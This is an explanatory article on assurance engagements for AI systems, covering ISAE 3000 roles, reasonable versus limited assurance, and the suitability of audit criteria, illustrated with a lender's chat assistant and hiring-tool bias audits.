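# Assurance Levels, Audit Evidence and Audit Opinions for AI Systems

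## What an assurance engagement is and how it came to be applied to AI

In an assurance engagement, an independent professional gathers evidence to judge a claim or activity against stated benchmarks, then reports the result to people who rely on that claim or activity but cannot easily check it themselves. The best-known example is the yearly audit of a company's accounts. Accountants also carry out assurance engagements on sustainability reports and compliance with particular laws, and for some years they have been extending the practice to AI systems and the companies that build them. The professional who does the work and signs the report is called the auditor. An auditor need not be an accountant, but anyone who invokes the international rules is expected to meet ethical and quality-control requirements at least as demanding as the accounting profession's own.

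Assurance engagements grew out of the separation between a company's owners and its managers. In the large companies of nineteenth-century Britain, shareholders put up the money while hired managers ran the business and kept its books, so the managers who wrote the accounts also had the most reason to flatter them. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, a review of the field, dates modern auditing from the Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, in which the British Parliament required directors to give investors audited financial statements. The first public accountancy bodies, which certified independent auditors, followed shortly afterwards. Much of later auditing practice makes sense from the shareholder's position. Shareholders who cannot inspect the ledgers need someone independent of the managers to do it for them. To compare two companies, they also need both auditors to use the same rules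 and much the same wording, or favourable reports on the two would mean different things.

People have long disputed whether audits deliver what they appear to deliver. Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997) described financial auditing as a "ritual of verification" whose main product is comfort. Mökander draws a fairly favorable lesson from this, that regular and open procedures can build trust between parties with competing interests even where nobody can remove every risk. Power's description can also be read more critically, as implying that people will pay for comfort whether or not the evidence behind it is good.

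### The parts of an engagement

ISAE 3000, which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board maintains, is the main international standard for assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Its text, reprinted in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2015), is abstract and easier to understand with an example.

Suppose a consumer lender puts a chat assistant on its website. The assistant answers 1,000,000 customer questions a quarter on topics such as late fees, early repayment and the right to cancel. The company that supplies the assistant (the provider) claims that at most 1% of the answers misstate a fee or a customer's rights. That would still mean up to 10,000 such answers a quarter, and a real rate of 3% would mean 30,000. Nobody at the lender can tell which rate is right by reading a handful of transcripts.

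Every engagement has at least three parties: the responsible party, the auditor and the intended users. The responsible party answers for what is being examined, and here it is the provider, which built the assistant and runs it. The intended users are the people who will make decisions based on the report. Here they are the lender's management, who must decide whether to keep the assistant running, and probably the lender's regulator. Customers have the most at stake, but few will ever read an assurance report. Where a report could reach a very wide public, ISAE 3000 allows the auditor to limit the intended users to major stakeholders with significant, common interests.

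The auditor cannot also be the responsible party or an intended user. The provider may be an intended user but not the only one, because an assurance engagement is meant to raise someone else's confidence. The provider may also be the "engaging party", which hires the auditor and agrees the terms. Company audits usually work this way too. This arrangement is an obvious weakness, which the profession tries to address with rules on fees, financial interests and side business.

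Roles can be hard to assign in an AI engagement. Brown (2026), of BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, notes in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* that the developer may be the responsible party while a separate technical firm does the measuring and a regulator or business customer commissions the work. In the lender's case, the lender is at least partly to blame for the wrong answers if it supplies the fee tables and one of them is out of date. If the provider built the assistant on another company's language model, that company holds some of the evidence but has no part in the engagement.

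The subject matter is what the auditor examines, in this case the million answers that the assistant gave in the quarter. ISAE 3000 distinguishes the subject matter from the result of measuring it, which is the provider's statement that at most 1% of the answers are wrong. The distinction matters because the statement allows up to 10,000 wrong answers, so a single wrong answer does not make it false, but a true error rate of 3% does.

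Criteria are the benchmarks for the judgement. For the lender, they would include the fee schedule in force on the day of each answer, the consumer-credit rules that set the customer's rights, and a definition of "misstate" precise enough for two people to mark the same answer the same way. The auditor needs enough relevant and reliable evidence, which might be transcripts, the provider's test records and its log of changes to the assistant. The auditor then writes a report that gives a conclusion at one of two levels of confidence, reasonable or limited assurance.

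Before accepting an engagement, an auditor working under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants text must check that these parts are in place and that the evidence will probably be obtainable. If the provider offers a contract but will not release transcripts, and the auditor expects to be unable to reach any conclusion, the auditor must decline unless the engagement is required by law.

### Who does the measuring

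In an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, usually the responsible party, measures the subject matter, and the auditor tests the result. The provider would mark a sample of its assistant's answers, calculate an error rate and sign a statement reporting it. The auditor would then look for reasons to doubt that statement. Company audits follow this pattern, since management prepares the accounts. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject matter. The provider would hand over the transcripts, and the auditor would draw the sample, mark the answers and report the error rate and a conclusion about it.

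Neither type of engagement can later become the other. If the auditor measured the figures, the engagement remains direct even if the provider later attaches a statement accepting responsibility for them. In an attestation engagement, the provider needs a reasonable basis for the 1% figure before the auditor arrives, and may not rely on the auditor's coming report in place of its own checking.

It is debatable which arrangement suits AI better. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic, Brown and colleagues (2024), all affiliated with BABL AI, describe close equivalents, which they call "direct assessment" and "indirect verification". They grant that direct assessment protects better against rubber-stamping, but they build their method on verification, partly because it is cheaper where a company already has an internal audit team, and partly because an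 auditor who runs the tests may lack the distance to judge how rigorous they were. The second reason has some force. Under verification, however, a provider that marks its own assistant's answers also chooses which answers to mark and writes the marking guide, and outsiders can find it hard to spot a generous choice in either.

### Consultancy, agreed-upon procedures and certification

Firms that sell assurance often sell other services under similar names. Consultancy is the easiest to distinguish from assurance. A consultant hired by the provider would look for the causes of wrong answers and suggest repairs for the provider's benefit, without issuing a conclusion for outsiders. A problem arises when one firm does both jobs. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, whose own firm sells AI assurance, gives the example of an evaluator who helped design the safety controls under review. The profession's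 ethics code lists this as a "self-review" threat.

Agreed-upon procedures look much more like assurance. The lender might ask an accounting firm to compare each of 500 transcripts from March with the fee schedule and a list of customer rights. The firm does that and reports that 9 of the 500 contained an error. That is 1.8%, which is above the claimed 1%, but the firm offers no opinion on whether the claim fails, and it had no duty to ask whether March was a typical month. In an assurance engagement, the auditor decides what to test and how much, and may have to do more work if something unexpected turns up.

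In the US, an attestation engagement does not always end in an opinion, because the attestation standards also cover agreed-upon procedures. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy*, an accounting firm's marketing page, presents agreed-upon procedures reports on AI as independent attestation engagements, which is correct by American usage. ISAE 3000, however, excludes agreed-upon procedures from assurance. A customer who takes "attestation" to mean that somebody has given an opinion will read too much into such a report.

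In certification, a body checks an organisation or product against a fixed standard and issues a certificate if it passes. The certificate that comes up most often in AI is for ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, including governance, policies, risk processes and documentation. Brown points out that a company can do all of this very well and still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs.

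Some certificates do involve testing the system. KPMG (2026) announced that one of its own AI platforms had earned the AIUC-1 certificate from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) after more than 900 technical tests. Even so, a reader mainly learns from a certificate that the product passed a particular standard. An assurance report contains a conclusion on a stated claim and a description of the work behind it.

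The distinction between certification and assurance may blur. In October, Bramwell (2026) reported in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountants' professional body, had joined with AIUC on a new product. It combines the AIUC-1 certificate with a SOC 2 examination, an accountant's report on a service provider's controls. According to Desai, the product includes retesting every quarter. The Journal of Accountancy, the AICPA's magazine, describes it as a pilot, with the full launch expected in early 2027.

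### Who brought the method to AI

The large audit firms were early to offer AI auditing or "assurance" services. Mökander lists EY's from 2018 and those of Deloitte, KPMG and PwC from 2020. The label covered a wide range of services then and still does. CPABC's *The trust problem with AI*, an article by Melissa Robertson of CPA Canada, the Canadian accountants' body, describes the firms' current offerings as ranging from consulting and advice to independent assessments. KPMG's own list, in CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings*, separates formal assurance from risk assessment and model validation. A buyer who hears that a big firm has "looked at" a vendor's AI therefore learns very little without knowing which service the vendor bought.

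The professional bodies later tried to define the term. In July 2025 CPA Canada and the AICPA released a joint paper on the accountant's role in AI assurance, the last in a series of three according to CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025). According to Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance*, the two bodies complain in the paper that people use "AI audit" and "AI assurance" for many different kinds of work, some of it by consultancies or internal teams that may not follow the same professional standards. They reserve "assurance" for an engagement in which the practitioner designs procedures based on risk and materiality, obtains sufficient appropriate evidence and expresses a conclusion in a report.

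They also acknowledge two obstacles. Suitable criteria are often missing, and many AI systems keep changing, so evidence from one date may be of little use in judging the system later. For the second problem, they suggest reports that cover a period, perhaps six months or a year. The lender's claim already covers a period of one quarter.

Accountants have a commercial interest in AI assurance. In *Building Trust in Emerging Systems* (2026), the Californian accounting body CalCPA asks state policymakers to build any AI assurance requirements on the profession's existing framework. The terminology is still unsettled. In the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware prefers "assurance over AI" to "AI audit", which could equally mean an auditor using AI to check a company's books. Caseware itself uses "evaluation report" because "assurance"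 is a regulated term in some places.

Among researchers, Lam and colleagues were some of the most explicit in borrowing from financial auditing. Their "criterion audit" is an independent external evaluation of an algorithmic system against set criteria, to determine whether the system meets a "normative framework" such as a law or a standard. The criteria must be standardised and public, and the purpose must be to measure compliance or give assurance against that framework. The auditors must have standardised training and accreditation, and the results must be at least partly public.

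The work then runs in five steps:

1. The auditor scopes the system, by questionnaire or interview, to learn how it works and which processes around it matter.
2. The audited company submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary view.
3. The auditor checks that the evidence is true, for instance by reading communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation.
4. The auditor publishes a report that shows which criteria the system met, the overall outcome and a formal opinion.
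5. The system receives a certification of the outcome, pass or fail.

Lam and colleagues have used the method on real audits under New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law requires little more than a calculation of how selection rates differ by race, ethnicity and sex. Lam and colleagues wrote fourteen criteria. Eight cover that calculation, three cover whether anyone at the company is accountable for bias, and three cover whether the company has assessed the risks. They treat the last six as preconditions for trusting the calculation.

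A criterion audit must be published, whereas the report of an ordinary ISAE 3000 engagement can be restricted to certain readers. It also needs an external rule to test against. The 1% is the provider's own promise, so a criterion audit of the lender's assistant would have to start from a law or a published standard on what customers must be told.

Governments have also begun to ask for outside checks. The White House's 29 September 2026 accord with leading AI companies calls on developers to have outside auditors or evaluators assess whether their internal controls work. As Desai points out, the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor or evaluator or what independence requires, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

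### Outputs that vary and uses nobody listed

A figure in a set of accounts stays the same each time someone reads it, but a chat assistant often answers the same question differently. Its language model builds a reply piece by piece, computing a probability for every possible next piece at each step, and the software usually picks among the likely ones partly by chance. Two customers who type the same question about the late fee may therefore get different amounts, one right and one wrong. The answer also depends on the wording of the question, the earlier conversation and any documents the assistant looks up. A system that can give different outputs for the same input is called stochastic. Brown, who thinks the accountants' framework fits AI well, concedes that nobody has yet settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample from such a system.

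The other difficulty is breadth. A general-purpose model is one that people can use for many tasks its maker did not individually specify, such as drafting a contract, writing code or explaining a loan. The lender's assistant may well run on such a model, but its instructions and documents limit it to the lender's business. That limit makes the 1% claim testable, because the auditor can identify the million answers the claim covers. If the model's maker claimed that the model was accurate on any question, an auditor would have no such list to draw from.

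## Reasonable and limited assurance under ISAE 3000

The lender and the provider have to decide how much assurance they want to pay for before the auditor reads any of the assistant's transcripts. ISAE 3000 offers two levels. In a reasonable assurance engagement, auditors work until the risk of approving a materially wrong claim is acceptably low, then directly state an opinion on whether the claim is free of material error. In a limited assurance engagement, they accept more risk, do less work and report whether they found anything that suggests a material error. An error is material if it could change the decisions of people who rely on the report. Neither level is a guarantee, since auditors test only a selection of items and most of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

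The text of ISAE 3000 reprinted by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants puts the two levels in parallel columns in only four numbered paragraphs, which cover understanding the subject, assessing risk and gathering evidence. Nearly everything else applies to both levels, although auditors must word the report differently for each.

### Accepting the engagement

Under ISAE 3000, subject matter or criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and vice versa. An auditor therefore cannot use limited assurance to report on a claim that nobody can test. For example, if two people cannot agree on whether an answer misstates the right to cancel, the auditor has the same problem at either level. Materiality is also the same at both levels because it depends on what the readers need. An error rate that would make the lender switch the assistant off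 is material in both kinds of engagement.

The engagement also needs a "rational purpose". For limited assurance, the auditor must expect to reach a level of confidence that is meaningful to the readers. The auditor should ask why the provider wants to leave anything out. If the provider excludes questions about early repayment, those may be the questions its assistant answers worst. The purpose seems more rational if the lender helped to choose the criteria.

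Suppose the provider agrees to reasonable assurance, then cannot find February's transcripts and asks the auditor to switch to a limited assurance engagement. ISAE 3000 forbids this because a lack of evidence is not an acceptable reason for moving down a level. A real change in what the lender needs could justify the switch, as could a misunderstanding about what the parties had ordered. Even then, the auditor must take into account evidence gathered before the switch, such as a finding that 14 of the first 500 answers were wrong.

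### Planning and assessing the risks

At both levels, the auditor plans which tests to run, when and on how many items. The auditor also asks whether the provider knows of any deliberate misstatement, has an internal audit team or used outside experts to prepare its figures. The auditor can discuss the plan with the provider but should be careful not to make the tests predictable. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, because a provider that knew which questions the auditor would put to the live assistant could correct only those answers. Tests of transcripts from a past quarter are harder to prepare for, provided that nobody can edit the transcripts.

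For limited assurance, the auditor identifies the areas where a material misstatement is likely and focuses on them. If the lender changed its late fee in February, the auditor might concentrate on answers about late fees from the following weeks. For reasonable assurance, the auditor has to identify and assess the risks of material misstatement and design tests that respond to them. The auditor would still look at the February change, but would also consider the risk that the assistant misdescribes cancellation rights throughout the quarter.

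The levels differ most in how the auditor must examine internal controls. The relevant controls are those over the preparation of the 1% figure, which may differ from the controls that keep the assistant accurate. Suppose the provider's software draws 2,000 transcripts a month, staff mark them, and a supervisor re-marks a tenth of them. An auditor giving limited assurance must consider this process but can rely largely on asking about it. An auditor giving reasonable assurance must judge whether the checks are well designed, for instance whether the supervisor can see the first marker's verdict, and must confirm that they exist by doing more than asking the staff, perhaps by inspecting the supervisor's marking sheets.

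A few marking sheets do not show that the supervisor did the second marking all quarter. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the auditor must test whether a control worked in practice if the auditor assumed that it did when assessing the risks, or if other tests cannot supply enough evidence on their own. The second case could easily arise with a chat assistant. If the provider deletes transcripts after 30 days, an auditor who arrives in April cannot mark January's answers again. The provider's own marking may be the main evidence left for January, and its value depends on the controls over it.

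### Gathering the evidence

At both levels, auditors can inspect records, watch people work, seek confirmation from outsiders, redo calculations, repeat a procedure, compare trends and ask questions. For limited assurance, they often rely more on questions and trends and examine fewer items. They may also use quarterly instead of monthly data and do less to check that the data are reliable.

An auditor might compare the provider's monthly error rates with the number of complaints about fees. For limited assurance, it might be enough that the two move in the same direction. For reasonable assurance, the comparison has to be precise enough to reveal a material misstatement. Complaints are probably too crude for that, because many customers who get a wrong answer never find out. The auditor would have to check the answers in a good number of transcripts.

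*AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a Compact article by KPMG staff, applies similar procedures to a hypothetical system that scores loan applicants. To test fairness, the auditor compares approval rates between demographic groups. To test reliability, the auditor reruns old applications, checks that the scores match and recalculates some by hand. For security, the suggested work includes checking access controls and inspecting roughly five to ten data-handling operations.

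The article advises auditors to report procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as direct tests of the model, separately from those that support limited assurance, such as reviews of controls and documents. ISAE 3000 does not divide procedures this way. Reasonable assurance sometimes requires tests of controls, and an auditor giving limited assurance may test some outputs directly. The assurance level depends on how much risk remains after all the work, so labelling each test with a level could mislead readers.

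### When limited work has to go deeper

If an auditor giving limited assurance finds something that suggests the claim may be materially wrong, the auditor must do more work until they can conclude either that the matter probably does not make the claim materially wrong or that it does. ISAE 3000 gives the example of criteria that permit a 10% error rate and a test that finds 9%. The result is within the limit, but it may be close enough that the auditor needs to do more work. By contrast, a possible error of 100 units where materiality is 10,000 would not generally call for more work.

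In the lender's case, suppose the auditor marks 500 randomly chosen answers and finds four errors, a rate of 0.8%, which is just inside the claim. But if the real rate were 1.5%, or 15,000 wrong answers in the quarter, a sample of 500 would still contain four errors or fewer about 13% of the time. The auditor would need to mark more answers or find another kind of evidence. If the provider refused to release more transcripts, the auditor would have a limitation of scope and could not issue a clean report.

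A limited assurance engagement can therefore become expensive when a system's error rate is close to the claimed limit. Choosing limited assurance might save the same provider a lot of money if its assistant made only one error in 1,000 answers, but very little if it made nine.

### Forming and writing the conclusion

At either level, the auditor weighs all the relevant evidence, including any that contradicts the claim, and adds up the errors the provider has not corrected. The auditor must also ask the provider to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant it knows of. This letter is required but is never enough evidence on its own, and a refusal to sign it also counts as evidence.

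Facts that emerge before the signing date can affect the conclusion. If the provider finds out in April, before the auditor signs, that its sampling software skipped every weekend conversation, the auditor must deal with that even if the planned tests are finished. After signing, the auditor has no duty to keep testing the claim, but may need to discuss a newly discovered fact about the quarter with the provider.

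The two favourable conclusions for the lender's assistant might read as follows.

| Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|
| "In our opinion, the provider's statement that at most 1% of the assistant's answers from 1 January to 31 March 2026 misstated a fee or a customer's rights is fairly stated, in all material respects." | "On the basis of the work described in this report, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the provider's statement that at most 1% of the assistant's answers from 1 January to 31 March 2026 misstated a fee or a customer's rights is not fairly stated, in all material respects." |

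The positive form commits the auditor to a view of the claim, whereas in the negative form the auditor reports only what they noticed, so readers need to know how much work the auditor did. A limited assurance report therefore ordinarily describes the procedures in more detail than a reasonable assurance report. It must also state that its level of assurance is "substantially lower". An auditor who finds the claim wrong, or cannot get the evidence, issues a modified opinion.

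### How wide limited assurance is

Limited assurance ranges from work that adds just enough to the readers' confidence to be "clearly more than inconsequential" to work that stops just short of reasonable assurance. The auditor judges where in that range to aim, based on what the readers need, what is usual for the subject and how much harm a wrong conclusion could do. Sometimes the harm could be so great that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful. The AI Assurance Levels that researchers have proposed for audits of frontier AI developers are a separate scale.

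ISAE 3000 says that auditors cannot ordinarily put a number on the level of assurance they obtain. A simple calculation still shows how widely that level can vary under the same conclusion. Suppose that the assistant's real error rate is 3%, three times the claimed limit, and that the auditor marks a random sample of answers. The chance of finding no errors is 54% with 20 answers, 16% with 60 and about 1% with 150. In each case, an auditor who found none could write that nothing had come to their attention. An actual engagement would include other work, and an auditor who marked only 20 answers might struggle to defend the level of assurance as meaningful. But the lender could not tell from the conclusion alone how many answers the auditor had marked.

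### Which AI claims can bear which level

An auditor can give either limited or reasonable assurance that a policy exists. Suppose the provider says that on 31 March it had an approved policy requiring tests before each new version of the assistant. The auditor can read the policy, check who approved it and confirm that it was in force. Limited assurance saves the auditor little work here because there are so few checks to leave out. The claim is also of little use to the lender, because it doesn't show that staff follow the policy.

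An auditor can give reasonable assurance that a control operated all year if the records cover the whole year. Suppose a compliance officer must approve every change to the assistant's instructions. The auditor would pick changes from different months and look for the approvals, and would also compare the list of changes with the software's release history in case someone made changes without recording them. Limited assurance is possible but less attractive, because it often relies on asking staff whether they followed the procedure, and direct observation is generally better evidence than their answers.

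A conclusion about a control also applies only to the period tested. SEEBURGER's *Attestation by an independent auditor* (2025), an example from outside AI, covers the design, implementation and effectiveness of controls over the German software company's cloud service from 11 June to 10 December 2025. The German version, SEEBURGER's *Bescheinigung BSI C5 nach ISAE 3000 Type 2* (2025), states that the auditor confirms no results after 10 December. A customer could not use this six-month report to support a claim about all of 2025 or about 2026.

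A practitioner can give reasonable assurance on the claim that the error rate is below 1% if the claim covers a stated period and set of answers, and if markers can apply the definition of an error consistently. The lender's claim meets the first condition and could meet the second with a good marking guide. The practitioner can also give limited assurance on it, most easily if the real rate is well below 1%.

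The auditor cannot promise at either level that next quarter's rate will stay below 1%. ISAE 3000 allows an opinion that a company has properly prepared a financial forecast under stated criteria, and an auditor could in principle give the same opinion on a forecast error rate. That opinion would cover how the provider made the forecast, and the forecast could still turn out wrong. Compact likewise advises auditors of AI to report on how the system performed when they assessed it and to avoid implying certainty about its future performance.

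An auditor cannot give reasonable or limited assurance on the claim "the system is safe" as it stands. The claim does not define which harms count, how often they may occur or under what conditions of use, and vague expectations are not suitable criteria. It also seems to cover the future. The provider could replace it with a narrower claim that an auditor could examine, such as that the assistant refused at least 99% of a published set of requests for other customers' data during a test in March. The report might then need to make clear that it does not cover safety as a whole, and the auditor should consider whether the provider chose this test because the assistant did badly on others.

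### The expectation gap and the example of sustainability reports

Auditors use the term "expectation gap" for the difference between what readers think an audit or assurance report promises and what the auditor has agreed to do. Limited assurance is particularly prone to this gap. A manager at the lender who reads that "nothing has come to our attention" may imagine that a thorough search found no errors, but the auditor could truthfully write the same sentence after a fairly light search.

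Sustainability reporting is the closest comparison, because auditors there use both levels on figures that are often hard to measure. The IAASB, which issued ISAE 3000, has written a separate standard for this work, ISSA 5000. Its staff published eight model reports in *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), of which five give limited assurance, two give reasonable assurance and one combines them. The model for a limited assurance report opens with the negative conclusion, followed soon afterwards by a warning that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement.

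Readers can learn from that warning which level is weaker, but not how far apart the two are in the case at hand. They have to work that out from the summary of procedures, which the IAASB staff mostly left unwritten in the model reports. The staff had good reason, since the work differs from one company to the next and they did not want to encourage boilerplate. But this means the most standardised parts of a limited assurance report are the least useful for telling a strong engagement from a weak one.

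When auditors judge materiality, ISAE 3000 lets them assume that readers know the subject reasonably well and will study the information with reasonable diligence. That may be true of a specialist in the lender's risk department, but it probably isn't true of a sales manager who sees the words "independently assured" on the provider's website. Clearer wording may help, but only tests on readers can show whether they trust a limited assurance report less than a reasonable one, and by how much.

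Combined reports may add to the confusion, because ISAE 3000 also allows separate conclusions at different levels. An auditor could give reasonable assurance on the approval of changes to the assistant and limited assurance on its error rate. This is a sensible way to match the work to the evidence, but the provider could advertise the stronger conclusion as though it covered both. The standard offers some protection against the crudest version of this, because an auditor who reports with a symbol, such as a badge on a website, must also make a written report readily available.

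The model sustainability reports also address uncertainty that audit work cannot remove. One includes a warning about estimates of "scope 3" emissions, which arise among a company's suppliers and customers. Companies may use different acceptable methods, so their figures may not be comparable. Error rates for AI assistants have the same weakness. If two providers each claim a 1% error rate but only one counts incomplete answers as wrong, clean reports on both claims give little indication of which assistant is better.

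The European Commission's *Targeted consultation on limited assurance standard* sought views on a delegated act, a form of secondary EU law, that would set out limited assurance standards.

### ISAE 3000 engagements on AI so far

PwC UK, for example, offers formal independent assurance over the controls around a client's AI systems, under professional standards such as the IAASB's. Because the engagement covers controls, it might show the lender that the provider reviews changes and monitors performance, but leave the 1% claim untested.

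Germany has gone further than most countries in writing criteria for such engagements. Its Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) maintains the cloud-security catalogue used for SEEBURGER's attestation. BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services* (AIC4) adds requirements for services that use machine learning, including requirements on performance, reliability, data quality, explainability and bias, from development to operation. KPMG's *IT assurance and attestation*, a list of the firm's German services, places AIC4 work under ISAE 3000 and lists AI systems separately under a German auditing standard, IDW PS 861. Two German reports on similar AI products could therefore follow different standards.

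In July 2026 the BSI opened a consultation on a broader framework called A5. The draft contains a basic set of criteria meant to apply to any AI technology or use, with an audit method based on ISAE 3000, according to *A5* (2026), a notice from the German security consultancy usd. Comments closed on 31 August.

Service lists and draft criteria are much easier to find than finished reports, except for the audits that EU law requires of large online platforms. This may be partly because auditors can restrict a report to particular readers. A buyer such as the lender would do well to ask the provider for the full report and check its level of assurance, the period it covers and the summary of work before relying on it.

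## Criteria: what an AI claim is measured against

A report can state its level of assurance, its period and the work behind it and still leave the lender unsure what counted as a wrong answer. Suppose a customer asks about late payment, and the assistant gives the correct fee but leaves out the five-day grace period. A lenient marker passes the answer because everything in it is true. A strict marker fails it because the customer will expect a fee on the first day. If a random sample of 2,000 answers contains 14 with false statements and 18 more with such omissions, the lenient marker reports an error rate of 0.7% and the strict one 1.6%. The provider's claim of at most 1% looks true only under the lenient marking.

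More testing cannot settle this disagreement, because the markers disagree about the criteria, not the facts. This is why ISAE 3000 makes suitable criteria a condition of accepting an engagement. If a law requires the auditor to go ahead without them, the report must not mention ISAE 3000. An auditor who discovers during the engagement that the criteria are unsuitable must consider withdrawing, and one who stays cannot give a clean conclusion.

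### The five tests

Suitable criteria are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The vendor of a hiring tool, for example, might claim that the tool is "fair", that it is "safe for general use", or that its selection rates stay within a stated ratio. A selection rate is the share of a group's applicants whom the tool puts forward, and the ratio divides that rate by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose the vendor promises a ratio of at least 0.8, because US federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a lower ratio as evidence of adverse impact. If the tool puts forward 200 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women, the rates are 40% and 30%, the ratio is 0.75 and the claim fails.

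Relevant criteria produce information that helps the intended users make a decision. The ratio is relevant to an employer worried about a discrimination claim, but much less relevant to one who wants to know whether the tool finds good staff. Fairness matters to almost everyone, but a verdict of "fair" would not tell an employer what the tool does. *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) therefore says that the parties to a fairness audit must agree on a definition beforehand. Reasonable definitions can conflict. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women can do the job, and the tool picks exactly those people, it has made no mistakes, but its ratio is 0.67. The tool would pass an audit that defines fairness as equal accuracy and fail one that requires similar selection rates.

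Complete criteria leave out nothing that could reasonably be expected to change the users' decisions. Suppose the vendor promises a ratio of at least 0.8 for sex and for race, and 100 people apply from each of four groups:

| Group | Put forward, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| White men | 40 |
| White women | 50 |
| Black men | 50 |
| Black women | 30 |

The overall rate is 45% for men and 40% for women, and it is also 45% for white applicants and 40% for Black applicants. Both ratios are 0.89, which is above the limit. But the rate for Black women is 0.6 times the rate for white women or Black men, so an employer relying on the two overall ratios would miss the worst result. Nobody could write complete criteria for "safe for general use" without first listing the uses and the harms.

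Criteria are reliable if different practitioners would reach reasonably consistent results with them in similar circumstances. ICAEW, an accountants' body in England and Wales, specifies "similarly qualified" practitioners, which matters when a marker needs to know employment law. Even the ratio is unreliable until someone defines "selected". If the employer interviews the 200 men and 150 women, then hires 40 of the men and 36 of the women, the ratio is 0.75 for interviews and 0.9 for hiring. If the criterion is just "fair" or "safe", two competent auditors might run different kinds of test.

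Neutral criteria produce information free from bias. A vendor that has seen both ratios could write the hiring ratio into its claim because it looks better. Every auditor would then calculate 0.9, so the criterion would be reliable but not neutral. A vendor that can define "safe" however it likes could likewise leave out the harms its product causes most often.

Finally, the intended users must be able to understand the result. A manager could misread "an impact ratio of 0.8" to mean that the tool selected 80% of women, but a sentence of explanation would prevent that. Misreadings of "safe for general use" are harder to prevent because readers will think they already understand the phrase. A hospital and a bank would each assume it covered their own use.

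Auditors decide how much weight to give each test in a particular engagement, so they may disagree about a criterion that is precise but narrow. Users also need access to the criteria, which the provider or auditor can publish or set out in the claim or the report. Access may be limited to the parties to a contract, but the auditor must alert readers to this in the report.

### The German standard for AI systems

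Auditors may presume that "established criteria" are suitable unless something suggests otherwise. These criteria come from laws or from recognised expert bodies that follow an open process, and they must still be relevant to the users. Auditors need to check criteria from any other source more closely.

The German institute of public auditors, the IDW, wrote an early standard specifically for AI, IDW PS 861, dated March 2023. The trade journal Betriebs-Berater (2023) reported that the IDW did so because AI systems typically differ depending on how people build, train and use them, and because companies' growing dependence on them raises the question of how to judge their reliability.

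Reports under IDW PS 861 are based on ISAE 3000, according to Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024). The firm, which offers these audits, lists criteria covering ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. The auditor concentrates on the company's description of its AI system and on management's explanations, so the engagement starts from the company's own account, as an attestation engagement does.

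Rödl & Partner's *AI in Business* (2025) breaks an AI system under the standard into five components. Applied to the lender's assistant, they might lead an auditor to ask:

- **Governance, compliance and monitoring:** who answers for the assistant, and what signals that a human must step in?
- **Data:** where do the fee tables come from, and who records changes to them?
- **Algorithms and models:** can the provider trace how the assistant reached an answer, and is it accurate enough for this use?
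- **Application:** do only tested and approved versions reach customers?
- **IT infrastructure:** who can get into the system, and could the provider restore it after a failure?

These questions are much more specific than "is the assistant trustworthy?", but they still leave much for the company to decide. Under the standard, a company derives its AI objectives from its own strategy, taking ethical values and legal requirements into account. If the provider decided that 97% accuracy was enough, the assistant could meet that objective while giving 30,000 wrong answers a quarter. The auditor would still have to judge whether 97% was a suitable criterion for the lender. Traceability is also difficult with a language model, because the provider can log the question, the instructions and the documents the assistant looked up, but usually cannot explain why the model produced one wording rather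 than another.

Firms advertise work under IDW PS 861, but finished reports do not seem to be public. PKF Fasselt offers to "support" clients in using the standard for quality assurance of their AI systems, which sounds more like consulting than an opinion for outsiders. According to E3 Magazine, KPMG follows the standard alongside ISO/IEC 42001 and its own framework. A customer reading a report that cites all three would need to know which one the conclusion is based on.

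### From a law to a list of criteria

A law can supply the benchmark, but an auditor usually can't check a system directly against the legal text. Lam and colleagues define audit criteria as verifiable or observable conditions, all of which a system must meet to count as compliant. Each condition must let the auditor form an unambiguous opinion from evidence they can get. Their fourteen criteria for New York's hiring-tool rule show how much the person writing the criteria has to add to the law.

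The eight criteria start from the calculation the law requires, a set of impact ratios by race or ethnicity, by sex and by combinations of the two. They cover the decisions a company makes before it arrives at those numbers. The company must define the tool, describe the dataset and say which demographic categories the data can support. It must define a positive outcome and its metric, identify the favoured and disfavoured groups, disclose the ratios and calculate whether differences in selection rates are statistically significant. A sub-criterion requires the company to justify its choice of positive outcome, so an auditor can challenge the use of hiring rates where interview rates would be more appropriate.

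Lam and colleagues added the governance criteria, which do not come from the wording of the law. They did so partly because regulators' guidance recommends internal oversight, and partly because their own audit work had convinced them that a company needs somebody accountable for bias. The company must name the accountable party, define its duties and prove that the party carried them out before the audit. This party must also have influence over changes to the product, not just a job title.

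The company must show that it completed a risk assessment, identified the relevant bias risks and evaluated them appropriately. Lam and colleagues illustrate how this assessment is linked to the calculation with a hiring tool that displays candidates over several pages. Recruiters are far more likely to contact the people on page one. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all score above the tool's cut-off, but 13 of the 20 places on page one go to men. The ratio is 1 when measured by the cut-off, but 7 divided by 13, or 0.54, when measured by places on page one. An auditor who saw only the spreadsheet would have little reason to question the cut-off.

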